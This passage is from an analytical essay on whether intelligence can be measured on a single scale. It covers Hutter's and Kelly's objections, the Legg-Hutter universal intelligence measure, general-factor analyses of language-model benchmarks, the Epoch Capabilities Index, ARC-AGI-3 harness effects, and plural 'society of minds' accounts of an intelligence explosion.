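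A change of scale can make even a finite-time divergence appear or vanish. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives an example from chess. Let perfect play have intelligence 1, and suppose that the best program at time t has intelligence t. Its score rises steadily to 1, where no further improvement is possible. Scoring the same programs by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, keeps them in the same order, but the best program's score becomes 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter says this is a mathematical singularity but probably not a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5.

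That judgement already assumes that we can compare the sizes of differences, which is more than a ranking allows. It is roughly what the Celsius scale does for temperature, where the zero and the unit are matters of convention but everything else is fixed. On such a scale, the scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 could just as well be 11, 12, 14 and 18. Each gain is still twice the one before, so the machines are still improving by larger and larger steps. But the percentage gains, which were 100 percent each time, are now 9, 17 and 29 percent. Growth at a constant percentage rate only makes sense if the scale also has a true zero. (A finite-time divergence needs less, because moving the zero or changing the unit cannot make an infinite quantity finite.)

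Calculations per second per dollar do have a true zero, so Kurzweil's exponential claim is meaningful for computing. It runs into difficulty when he extends it to intelligence. Kevin Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and quotes his reply in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on Kelly's blog The Technium. Kurzweil answered that intelligence grows by levels in a hierarchy. Each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last, so exponential progress in computation and complexity adds levels linearly. Kelly regards this as almost the opposite of an explosion.

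Kelly has a point against anyone who infers an intelligence explosion directly from growth in computing power. But linear growth in levels isn't evidence against an explosion either, unless we know how much difference a level makes. If a human is one level above a chimpanzee, even a steady gain of one level per decade would transform the world.

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion faces the same problem, because his proportionality thesis needs a meaning for "10 percent more intelligent". Arguments about speed avoid this problem. When programs do research on faster and faster computers, their speed doubles, and speed has a unit and a true zero. But Hutter warns that speed isn't the same as intelligence. If a program and its whole environment run twice as fast, nothing changes from the program's point of view. If two programs always give the same answers but one is faster, it's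 debatable whether the faster one is more intelligent.

### The case against one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. They conclude that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary, because there are huge numbers of possible goals and environments and no correct way to sort and weigh them. If one model gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will always give a very different result.

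Suppose a machine starts with a score of 1 on each of three tasks, and its score on the first doubles every year while the others never change. After ten years its scores are 1,024, 1 and 1. The ordinary average has risen 342-fold. The geometric mean, the cube root of the scores' product, has risen about tenfold. The lowest score, which is what matters if every task is essential, has not risen. A plot of the ordinary average would appear to show exponential growth in general intelligence, although the machine has improved at only one task.

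Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that measuring intelligence against humans doesn't help much. People need a very particular environment and would fail at almost everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They are good at seeing and grasping objects, but bad at arithmetic and at holding many things in mind. Judging other minds by what humans do well is as unfair as judging humans by how well they echolocate compared with dolphins. IQ tests at best correlate with broader abilities in people, and a machine might do well on the tests without having those abilities.

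We should instead expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, an unfamiliar mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain. One of their examples is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changes that no person would notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't perceive, although many critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understood nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. So an absurd mistake by a machine is weak evidence of its overall ability, and so is a brilliant result on one test.

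They build on *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), in which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls today's chatbots savant systems, meaning systems that are far better than people at some things and clearly worse at others. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it may invent facts or agree with whatever its user believes. Schneider contrasts savants with "strict AGI", a machine whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from a normal human's. She doubts that anyone will build one, because engineers would have to remove superhuman abilities just to fit the definition.

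However, Schneider doesn't think this makes superintelligence less likely. She argues that a savant could lose its weaknesses while keeping its strengths, and so become superintelligent without ever resembling a human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this would be possible even on a single scale, just as two hikers can pass the three-quarter mark up a mountain by different paths. Savant systems are therefore better evidence against a human-like stage than against an explosion. People who wait for a machine with a human-like mix of abilities before worrying might miss the start of the explosion.

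Kelly goes further and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He criticizes a graph in Bostrom's book that places minds along a line from small animals to geniuses. If intelligence had a single dimension, he argues, we should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and no one can. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He compares the line to the old, mistaken idea of evolution as a ladder. Every living species has an equally long history of successful reproduction, so evolution looks more like a disc spreading outward.

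The animals are good evidence against a total order. But Hutter finds it obvious that a human is more intelligent than a dog, and a dog more intelligent than a worm, even if nobody can say exactly why. Both can be right, because a partial order can rank members that are far apart without ranking those that are close. The machines in Bostrom's forecast are supposed to be far from us, so a partial order could still rank them above us.

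Kelly's argument about trade-offs is a stronger objection to an explosion, because it would rule out minds like C. He says that engineers can't optimize everything at once, and that specialists will outperform a general-purpose mind just as proper tools outperform a Swiss army knife. In his view, machines will exceed us in many dimensions, but no single machine will do everything better than we do.

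Trade-offs exist when resources are fixed. Suppose a mind has a budget of 18 points to spread over the three tasks. B puts 6 on each, and any other split leaves some task with less than 6. But C has 25 points, so it can be better than B at all three tasks, even though it could be better still at any one of them by neglecting the others. A machine that loses to a specialist at each task also doesn't necessarily lose to a human, since humans are generalists too. Kelly's argument would need a reason why machines can't have much larger budgets than brains, and the steady fall in the price of computing makes such a reason hard to find.

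Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from that of machines. That difference is a good reason to expect different strengths, but it doesn't show that there are human strengths machines will never match.

### What an explosion needs

Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition needs only a list of domains, a comparison within each, and superiority in almost all of them. It doesn't need a total order, or even weights for the domains. Müller's objection therefore applies to what Bostrom says about parity, but not to his definition.

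Near-dominance works well as a test of the end result but less well as a test of each step. Three minds might score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three tasks. The second beats the first at two tasks, the third beats the second at two, and the first beats the third at two. With a hundred tasks, there can be a longer cycle in which each machine is better than its predecessor at 99 tasks, yet the hundredth redesign leads back to the original machine. A designer would probably notice this, but it shows that being "better at nearly everything" at each step isn't enough to establish overall progress. Any losses also have to stay small, or the same abilities have to keep improving.

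Chalmers assumes less. As Hutter summarizes him, he avoids defining intelligence by arguing that many cognitive capacities correlate with it, that these capacities might explode, and that intelligence might therefore explode too. His argument needs only one capacity that lets a system build another system with even more of it, and that correlates with the other capacities we care about.

The correlation between abilities has to hold across successive machines, not just among people, because a machine can improve in ways that people never vary. A program that learns to write perfect code, for example, might become no better at judging character. If the correlation breaks, some ability will still have exploded, but it may not be what we meant by intelligence.

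An even narrower version doesn't assume the correlation at the start and requires only skill at AI research. Good's feedback loop runs on machines designing better machines, and a designer doesn't also need to be good at poetry. If task 1 in the table is AI research, then A, the lopsided mind, matters more for an explosion than B, whichever is more intelligent overall. A could design C, which wouldn't share A's weaknesses at the other two tasks.

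I think this is the best reply. It replaces intelligence with something measurable on a scale with a true zero, such as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work in the same time. It also means that strange intelligence could lead to an explosion rather than prevent one, since a system that excelled at AI research would be enough, even if it were poor at other things. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. This is the explosion Good described, and it relies on the kind of comparison that Kelly calls meaningless.

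But AI research is itself a bundle of tasks, including choosing problems, writing code, running experiments and judging results. A machine that is superhuman at three of these and poor at the fourth may still have to wait for people. Research ability therefore also has many dimensions, but they are easier to compare than those of general intelligence because all the tasks serve the same end. One can say how much poor judgment of results slows down research, but not how much poor echolocation should reduce a score for general intelligence.

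### A formula that ranks every agent

If someone could justify one set of weights, we could rank every pair of minds after all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a set in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent takes actions, and an environment sends back observations and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

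In one of their examples, the environment repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar whenever it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head earns an average of 50 cents per round, and an agent that always guesses two earns 25 cents. An agent that keeps count of the results could also do well if the coins turned out to be biased.

The measure combines an agent's results in all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate:

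Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is π's expected reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum runs over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth.

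The measure gives every agent one number between 0 and 1, so it produces a total order. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports that it orders simple adaptive agents sensibly but is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximize expected reward across all these environments, gets the highest score. No computer can run AIXI, but better and better machines could approach its score.

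This scale has a ceiling, so nothing on it can grow exponentially for long, contrary to what Kurzweil would expect. Hutter accepts that the ceiling, taken at face value, makes an intelligence explosion impossible, but he adds two qualifications. Humans may be so far below the ceiling that the climb would look like an explosion to us, and near the top a tiny lead in score might decide which agent survives or holds power.

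The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Mathematicians fix this by choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, as the reference. Suppose that on one reference machine the three tasks in the table have descriptions of 1, 3 and 4 bits, giving them weights of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. A then scores 5.1 and B scores 4.1. On another machine the descriptions might take 4, 1 and 3 bits. A would then score 2.2 and B would still score 4.1, which puts B ahead of A.

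Changing the machine provably changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This difference is negligible for many purposes, such as compressing a very long file. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the length is in the exponent, so if the translator takes 100 bits, the relative weights of two environments can shift by a factor of 2^100 (about 10^30) or more.

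Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any computable way of behaving, however stupid, such as always taking the same action, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to this behaviour and never gives reward again once it deviates. Some reference machine gives this environment a very large weight. Measured on that machine, the stupid agent scores close to the maximum, and the original AIXI can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", an unusually strong retreat given that Hutter co-invented the measure.

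Such a machine is contrived, because someone has to build the favoured behaviour into it, and ordinary programming languages probably give less perverse results. But excluding contrived machines requires a criterion for natural ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an obvious criterion, that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, fails because someone has to choose the standard. Even with a reasonable machine, the emphasis on simplicity is debatable. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 or fewer.

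Legg and Hutter's formula does produce a total order, but its weights depend on the choice of machine. This dependence supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that every weighting is somewhat arbitrary.

Leike and Hutter also proved that if every computable environment counts, every way of behaving is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. For each agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else, so no agent dominates another. C dominates A and B in the table only because the table leaves out the perverse tasks at which C would lose. The words "of interest" in Bostrom's definition exclude such tasks, which makes superintelligence relative to what somebody cares about.

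### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces this debate to two background views. Realists hold that intelligence is a single universal process that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, that each makes sense only in its own context, and that comparisons between different kinds of system are impossible or meaningless. Few people in the debate disagree about which tests a given machine passes. Many researchers fall between the two views. For instance, one can believe in a universal process and still test abilities one at a time because nobody has a good universal test.

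The two views lead to opposite readings of the same results:

| Observation | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models improve at many tasks | They are converging on general intelligence | Developers are optimizing for particular benchmarks |
| New abilities appear suddenly | The models have made a real leap | Pass-or-fail scoring makes gradual gains look sudden |
| Some failures persist | Parts are missing, and engineers can add them | Machine and human cognition are fundamentally mismatched |

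A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled, which works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest. Realists say that ants and humans have different solutions to the same problem, finding a path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that the ant has no such problem and that we impose it from outside.

If pluralists are right, the problem goes deeper than the choice of weights. A, B and C never really take the same test, so the table above is wrong to score them in shared columns. Then C doesn't dominate the others, and both Bostrom's definition and Legg and Hutter's formula fail. But strict pluralism has a problem too, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent explains nothing.

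A realist can accept that systems are only partially ordered. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that there can be a best way to turn computing resources into performance without a linear ranking of all systems, since different systems might be optimal under different limits on memory, time or energy.

The choice between the two views matters less for an intelligence explosion than it seems. Pluralists have a strong case for doubting that a human and a machine understand a sentence in the same sense, but a much weaker one when it comes to AI research, because we can judge research by its products. A chip that runs twice as fast, or a training method that needs half the computing power, is the same improvement whatever kind of mind finds it. If machines made such improvements faster and faster, and each improvement made them better at finding the next, AI research would explode even if no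 two of the minds shared a common measure of intelligence.

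## Do the measured abilities of AI systems line up on a single scale?

A single scale of intelligence could be a useful approximation. If systems that are good at one task tend to be good at the others, one number per system captures most of the variation in their scores, and few pairs are hard to rank. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for over a century, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

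### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that look unrelated. He attributed this to a single quantity, g, for general intelligence. Statistically, g is a general factor, meaning one component that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. According to David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores, and values of g from independently designed sets of tests correlate at above 0.95.

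A common way to find such a factor is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each of K tests. After rescaling every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, the analyst looks for a weighted sum of the scores:

G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_K z_K

Here z₁ is a person's rescaled score on the first test and v₁ is its weight. The squared weights must add up to 1. The first principal component is the G with the largest variance across people, and its share of the total variance is its own variance divided by K. The second component is the G with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

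If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the first component is proportional to the sum of the two scores and explains 90 percent of the variation. The difference between the scores explains the other 10 percent. If every pair among K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. For ten tests with correlations of 0.5, that is 55 percent.

Every table has a first component, so only its size is informative. Researchers shuffle each column separately, which removes the correlations between columns, and repeat the analysis many times to see how large a first component chance would produce.

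Even a large general factor doesn't show that the tests measure one thing. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, but in 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on its own sample of many small processes. Suppose a mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests then have about 25 processes in common, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Ten such tests would produce a general factor that accounts for about 55 percent of the variance, as in people, although no single process is used in every test. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and become correlated because each helps the others develop.

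### Is the human factor relevant to machines?

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends g as a measure of how people differ, but considers it "completely irrelevant to AI". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's reasons, along with his own replies, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*.

Pinker says that g describes differences within the narrow range that humans occupy, and probably reflects the overall fitness of the nervous system. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines also tend to have better suspension and sound systems, but nobody can learn from the rating how an engine works or how to build a supervehicle. He adds that simple programs have beaten people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits, since the 1970s, and that this doesn't help to cure cancer.

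The 1970s programs illustrate Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point that a machine can do well on IQ tests without the broader abilities that go with high scores in people. But machines might still have a general factor of their own, as the cars in Pinker's comparison do.

Aaronson's reply, which doesn't depend on g, is to imagine a mind that exceeds von Neumann's in understanding by as much as von Neumann's exceeded the average person's. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the size of human brains, so he sees no reason to think our brains are close to the limits of what is physically possible. This is a good argument that much greater intelligence can exist, but it leaves open whether different abilities would rise together as intelligence increased.

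Pinker also thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3, an early language model. He had a point, because a general factor describes differences within a population and there were few comparable models at the time. There are now hundreds, so researchers can treat them as the test takers.

### Did the factor rise and fall?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Developers seldom run old benchmarks on new models or new benchmarks on old ones, so he had scores for only 42 percent of the model-benchmark pairs. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the following benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For these models, the first component explained 90 percent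 of the variation in scores, with almost equal weights on all five benchmarks.

His most striking result comes from analysing each period separately, without GPQA Diamond:

| Release period | Models | Share of first component | Share that shuffled scores exceed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
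| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% | too few models |

Krakauer argues that the factor rose because every laboratory was training larger models by the same recipe, and fell when they began to specialize in step-by-step reasoning, tools and code. But the final 64 percent comes from only four models. Shuffled scores reach that level one time in twenty with seven models, and more often with fewer, so the figure could well be due to chance. Krakauer calls the result descriptive.

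A more reliable comparison uses all five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods. The share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92 to 77 percent between them. Krakauer takes this as real divergence between models, but the share could also fall if models became more alike in general ability. Suppose every score is the sum of a general ability with variance 4 and a separate ability, specific to that test, with variance 1. The tests then have correlations of 0.8, and the first component of five tests explains 84 percent of the variance. If the variance of general ability falls to 1, the correlations drop to 0.5 and the share to 60 percent, although no model has become more specialized. Something like this may have happened, because average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, which left the models less room to differ.

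Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, and he concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the subtraction itself would produce most of this pattern. When the weights are nearly equal, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a high score on one benchmark forces low scores elsewhere. For five benchmarks this makes the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The remaining positive correlations between MATH and GPQA Diamond, and between GSM8K and HumanEval, are more informative. They suggest that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate abilities.

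### Larger samples

Studies of other models also find one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, attributes 66 percent of the variation on 12 tests to it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75 percent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70 percent and finds that up to three components were larger than chance would produce.

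The most recent of these studies, Louis Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), gives little support to a continuing fall. It used a public leaderboard from July 2026, with 96 model configurations (models at particular settings, such as high reasoning effort) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 79 percent of the variance, and no other component explained more than expected by chance.

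Researchers agree less about how many smaller factors there are. Zhu cites one study that found three and another that found eight, and notes that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors. The *ADELE technical blog* also attributes the disagreement to changes in the models studied and to benchmark sets that cover too few cognitive abilities.

These shares are higher than the usual figure for people, but that doesn't mean models are more general. Models vary widely in size and release date, and older ones tend to be worse at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the time trend from Krakauer's 19 models reduces the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent, though all the correlations between benchmarks stay positive. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the factor.

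Zhu also tested whether a general score predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. He held out each of four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. Their simple average explained 77 percent of the variation. Three factors explained 81 percent, but a single score did better than three factors with another family of prediction methods. This is probably the best evidence for a single scale, because a component can fit the data it was calculated from without predicting other results. But the other eleven always included three benchmarks of similar work, so the result doesn't show how well the average would predict performance on a really new kind of task.

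### How to fit one number to a model

The research organization Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The index borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

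expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a positive slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score goes from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

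Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models connect them. For example, if model A beat model B on one benchmark and B beat model C on another, that is evidence that A is more capable than C.

The formula assumes a single scale and doesn't test for one. Since every slope is positive, the model with the higher C should do better on every benchmark, so in theory two models can't have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method, acknowledges that one number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities and treats the assumption as a simplification. In the paper's data, the single scale explained an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Claude models did better than predicted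 on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates a model's capability index from only the mathematics or only the software benchmarks, which shows how its ability in that domain differs from its overall ability. For example, a model can have an index of 155 overall and 160 in mathematics.

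The units of the index are also a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scale has no true zero and percentage growth on it is meaningless. Differences between scores are supposed to be comparable, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a difference depends on assumptions in the statistical model. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. Linear growth in the index can therefore correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

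### One ability or many?

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two ways a general factor could arise, both of which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In what he calls the deep world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

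Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world because of the second component in the index's data. A model scores high on this component if it does well on tasks where it acts as an agent and poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so he named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was barely larger than chance would produce, and Burnham considers it weak evidence.

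Shared training data is another possible cause. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer notes that this could produce correlations without any common mechanism. Their developers also train with the same well-known benchmarks in mind.

The cause matters for Chalmers's argument, which depends on abilities rising together from one machine to the next. They would in the deep world, but in the contingent world the ability to do AI research could improve quickly while other abilities didn't improve at all. Comparing released models can't show which world we are in. A better test would be to train a model on one kind of task and measure how much it improves at others that its developers never worked on.

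### The same model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that humans could solve every game when the benchmark appeared, while the best models scored under 1 percent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but it scored only 7.8 percent on these games.

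OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. As The Decoder explains, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarized older material, and the score rose to 38.3 percent. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent on the official test, which is far above GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the official harness but below its score with OpenAI's.

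ARC Prize later began publishing results for two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning between requests. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 100 percent with the adapted harness, according to Hamza Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

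Much of what looked like a weakness in reasoning was therefore a weakness in memory, and better software removed it. This is a reason not to treat every gap in a model's abilities as permanent. It also means that a scale ranks combinations of a model and its software. ARC Prize has good reason to use one standard harness, since developers could otherwise gain points by writing software for the test. But results from the adapted harness may be a better guide to what a model can do in practice.

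### Where the approximation fails

How well a single scale predicts which of two models will score higher on a test depends mostly on how far apart they are in general ability. In the earlier example, general ability has a variance of 4 and each specific ability a variance of 1, so the first component explains 84 percent of the variation on five tests. If scores are normally distributed, a model that leads by two standard deviations in general ability would score lower on a given test only about one time in 400. With a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation, it would score lower 36 percent of the time.

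A single scale therefore distinguishes generations of models well, but not rivals released in the same month. Real benchmarks disagree about as often as this example suggests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen models would rank in opposite orders on two such benchmarks about 23 percent of the time.

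Some tests agree less closely. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared the ARC-AGI puzzles with LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that a better score on one often didn't mean a better score on the other. A single scale can also undervalue highly specialized models. Epoch AI warns that such a model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

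An average can also hide weaknesses, as it did for the imaginary machine that improved at only one of three tasks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses published scores for GPT-5 in ten areas of cognition. Their ordinary average is 58 percent, but their geometric mean is 16 percent. The geometric mean would have been zero if Fourati had not replaced GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories with a tiny positive number.

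Comparisons between models and people are the least reliable, because the correlations between test scores come only from models. When ARC-AGI-3 was released, people scored far higher on it than any model, although few of them could have answered the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. A scale that ranks models well can therefore place people at very different levels depending on the test.

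## Could many different kinds of intelligence together cause the break?

In the plural account of a singularity, new combinations of unlike minds cause the break, and no single mind has to move up a scale of intelligence. In the earlier example, for instance, mind A scored 9, 2 and 5 on three tasks, while mind B scored 6 on each. A team that gives each task to its better member scores 9, 6 and 6. The team dominates both A and B, although neither has improved at anything.

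Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply this idea to the future of AI in their *Science* essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the picture of one enormous, self-improving mind as "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that intelligence is relational, that earlier leaps in intelligence created new social units, and that AI continues the series.

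### From cells to cities

By "relational", they mean that intelligence arises from the interaction of different perspectives. Like Kelly, they deny that a machine can simply have more or less of it than a human. They also find "human scale" unclear as a standard, because human intelligence is already collective. Agüera y Arcas gives some evidence for this in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence. In one study, most people couldn't draw a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain in the right places, even if they owned one. He concludes that humanity is already collectively superintelligent, while individuals are only "smart-ish".

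The bicycle is good evidence that people rely on what others know. But no society of chimpanzees, however large, has built one, so the ability of individual members must matter too.

Evans and colleagues' second premise is that each earlier leap in intelligence produced a new social unit of cognition rather than a better brain. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over periods longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't know what they did for the economy, but the system still worked. Evans and colleagues' other example, that primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, fits less well because the theory behind it links larger groups to larger brains, so individual brains were improving too.

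The chapter places these leaps in a longer series that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry call major evolutionary transitions. In such a transition, smaller entities that used to reproduce independently join into a larger one that reproduces only as a whole. They divide labour, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. Single cells became animals this way. The biologists' 1995 list has eight transitions and ends with human language.

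AI only partly fits the list. People and AI systems divide labour, and a trained model is arguably a new way to store information, but people can still have children without AI, so it doesn't meet the condition about reproduction. Agüera y Arcas stresses that people have become so dependent on machines that mass death would follow if an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon destroyed a country's electronics. That seems right, but this dependence is on electronics in general, so any merger of this kind had largely happened before modern AI.

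He also says that the transitions are speeding up, because better learners reach the next transition sooner. This would supply the acceleration that a singularity needs. However, he himself added farming, cities, industry and AI to the biologists' list, and all four are recent. Modis's complaint about Kurzweil's milestones applies here too, since recent events always look more important.

Evans and colleagues don't say how fast their society of minds would grow, but a simple model shows what could make it accelerate. Ten kinds of mind form 45 pairs, and a hundred kinds form 4,950. Suppose that every pair has the same small chance each year of giving rise to a further kind. The number of kinds, n, then follows

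dn/dt = an(n − 1)/2

where a is that yearly chance. For large n this is hyperbolic growth, with a finite-time divergence, even if no kind is more intelligent than any other. But if each kind has only a few useful partners, however many others exist, growth is merely exponential. The plural account therefore depends on how many combinations are worth making, and the essay has no evidence on that.

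### A debate inside one network

The essay relies heavily on an experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. The team studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They hypothesized that these chains work like a conversation between people with different views, which they call a society of thought.

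They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models, then used another AI model to detect conversational behaviour in the text. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains were about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those of DeepSeek-V3, its closest ordinary relative, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

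To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues intervened inside a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. They found an internal feature that is active when a speaker in a conversation expresses surprise, as in "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model played an arithmetic game. A player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent when they strengthened the feature and fell to 23.8 percent when they weakened it.

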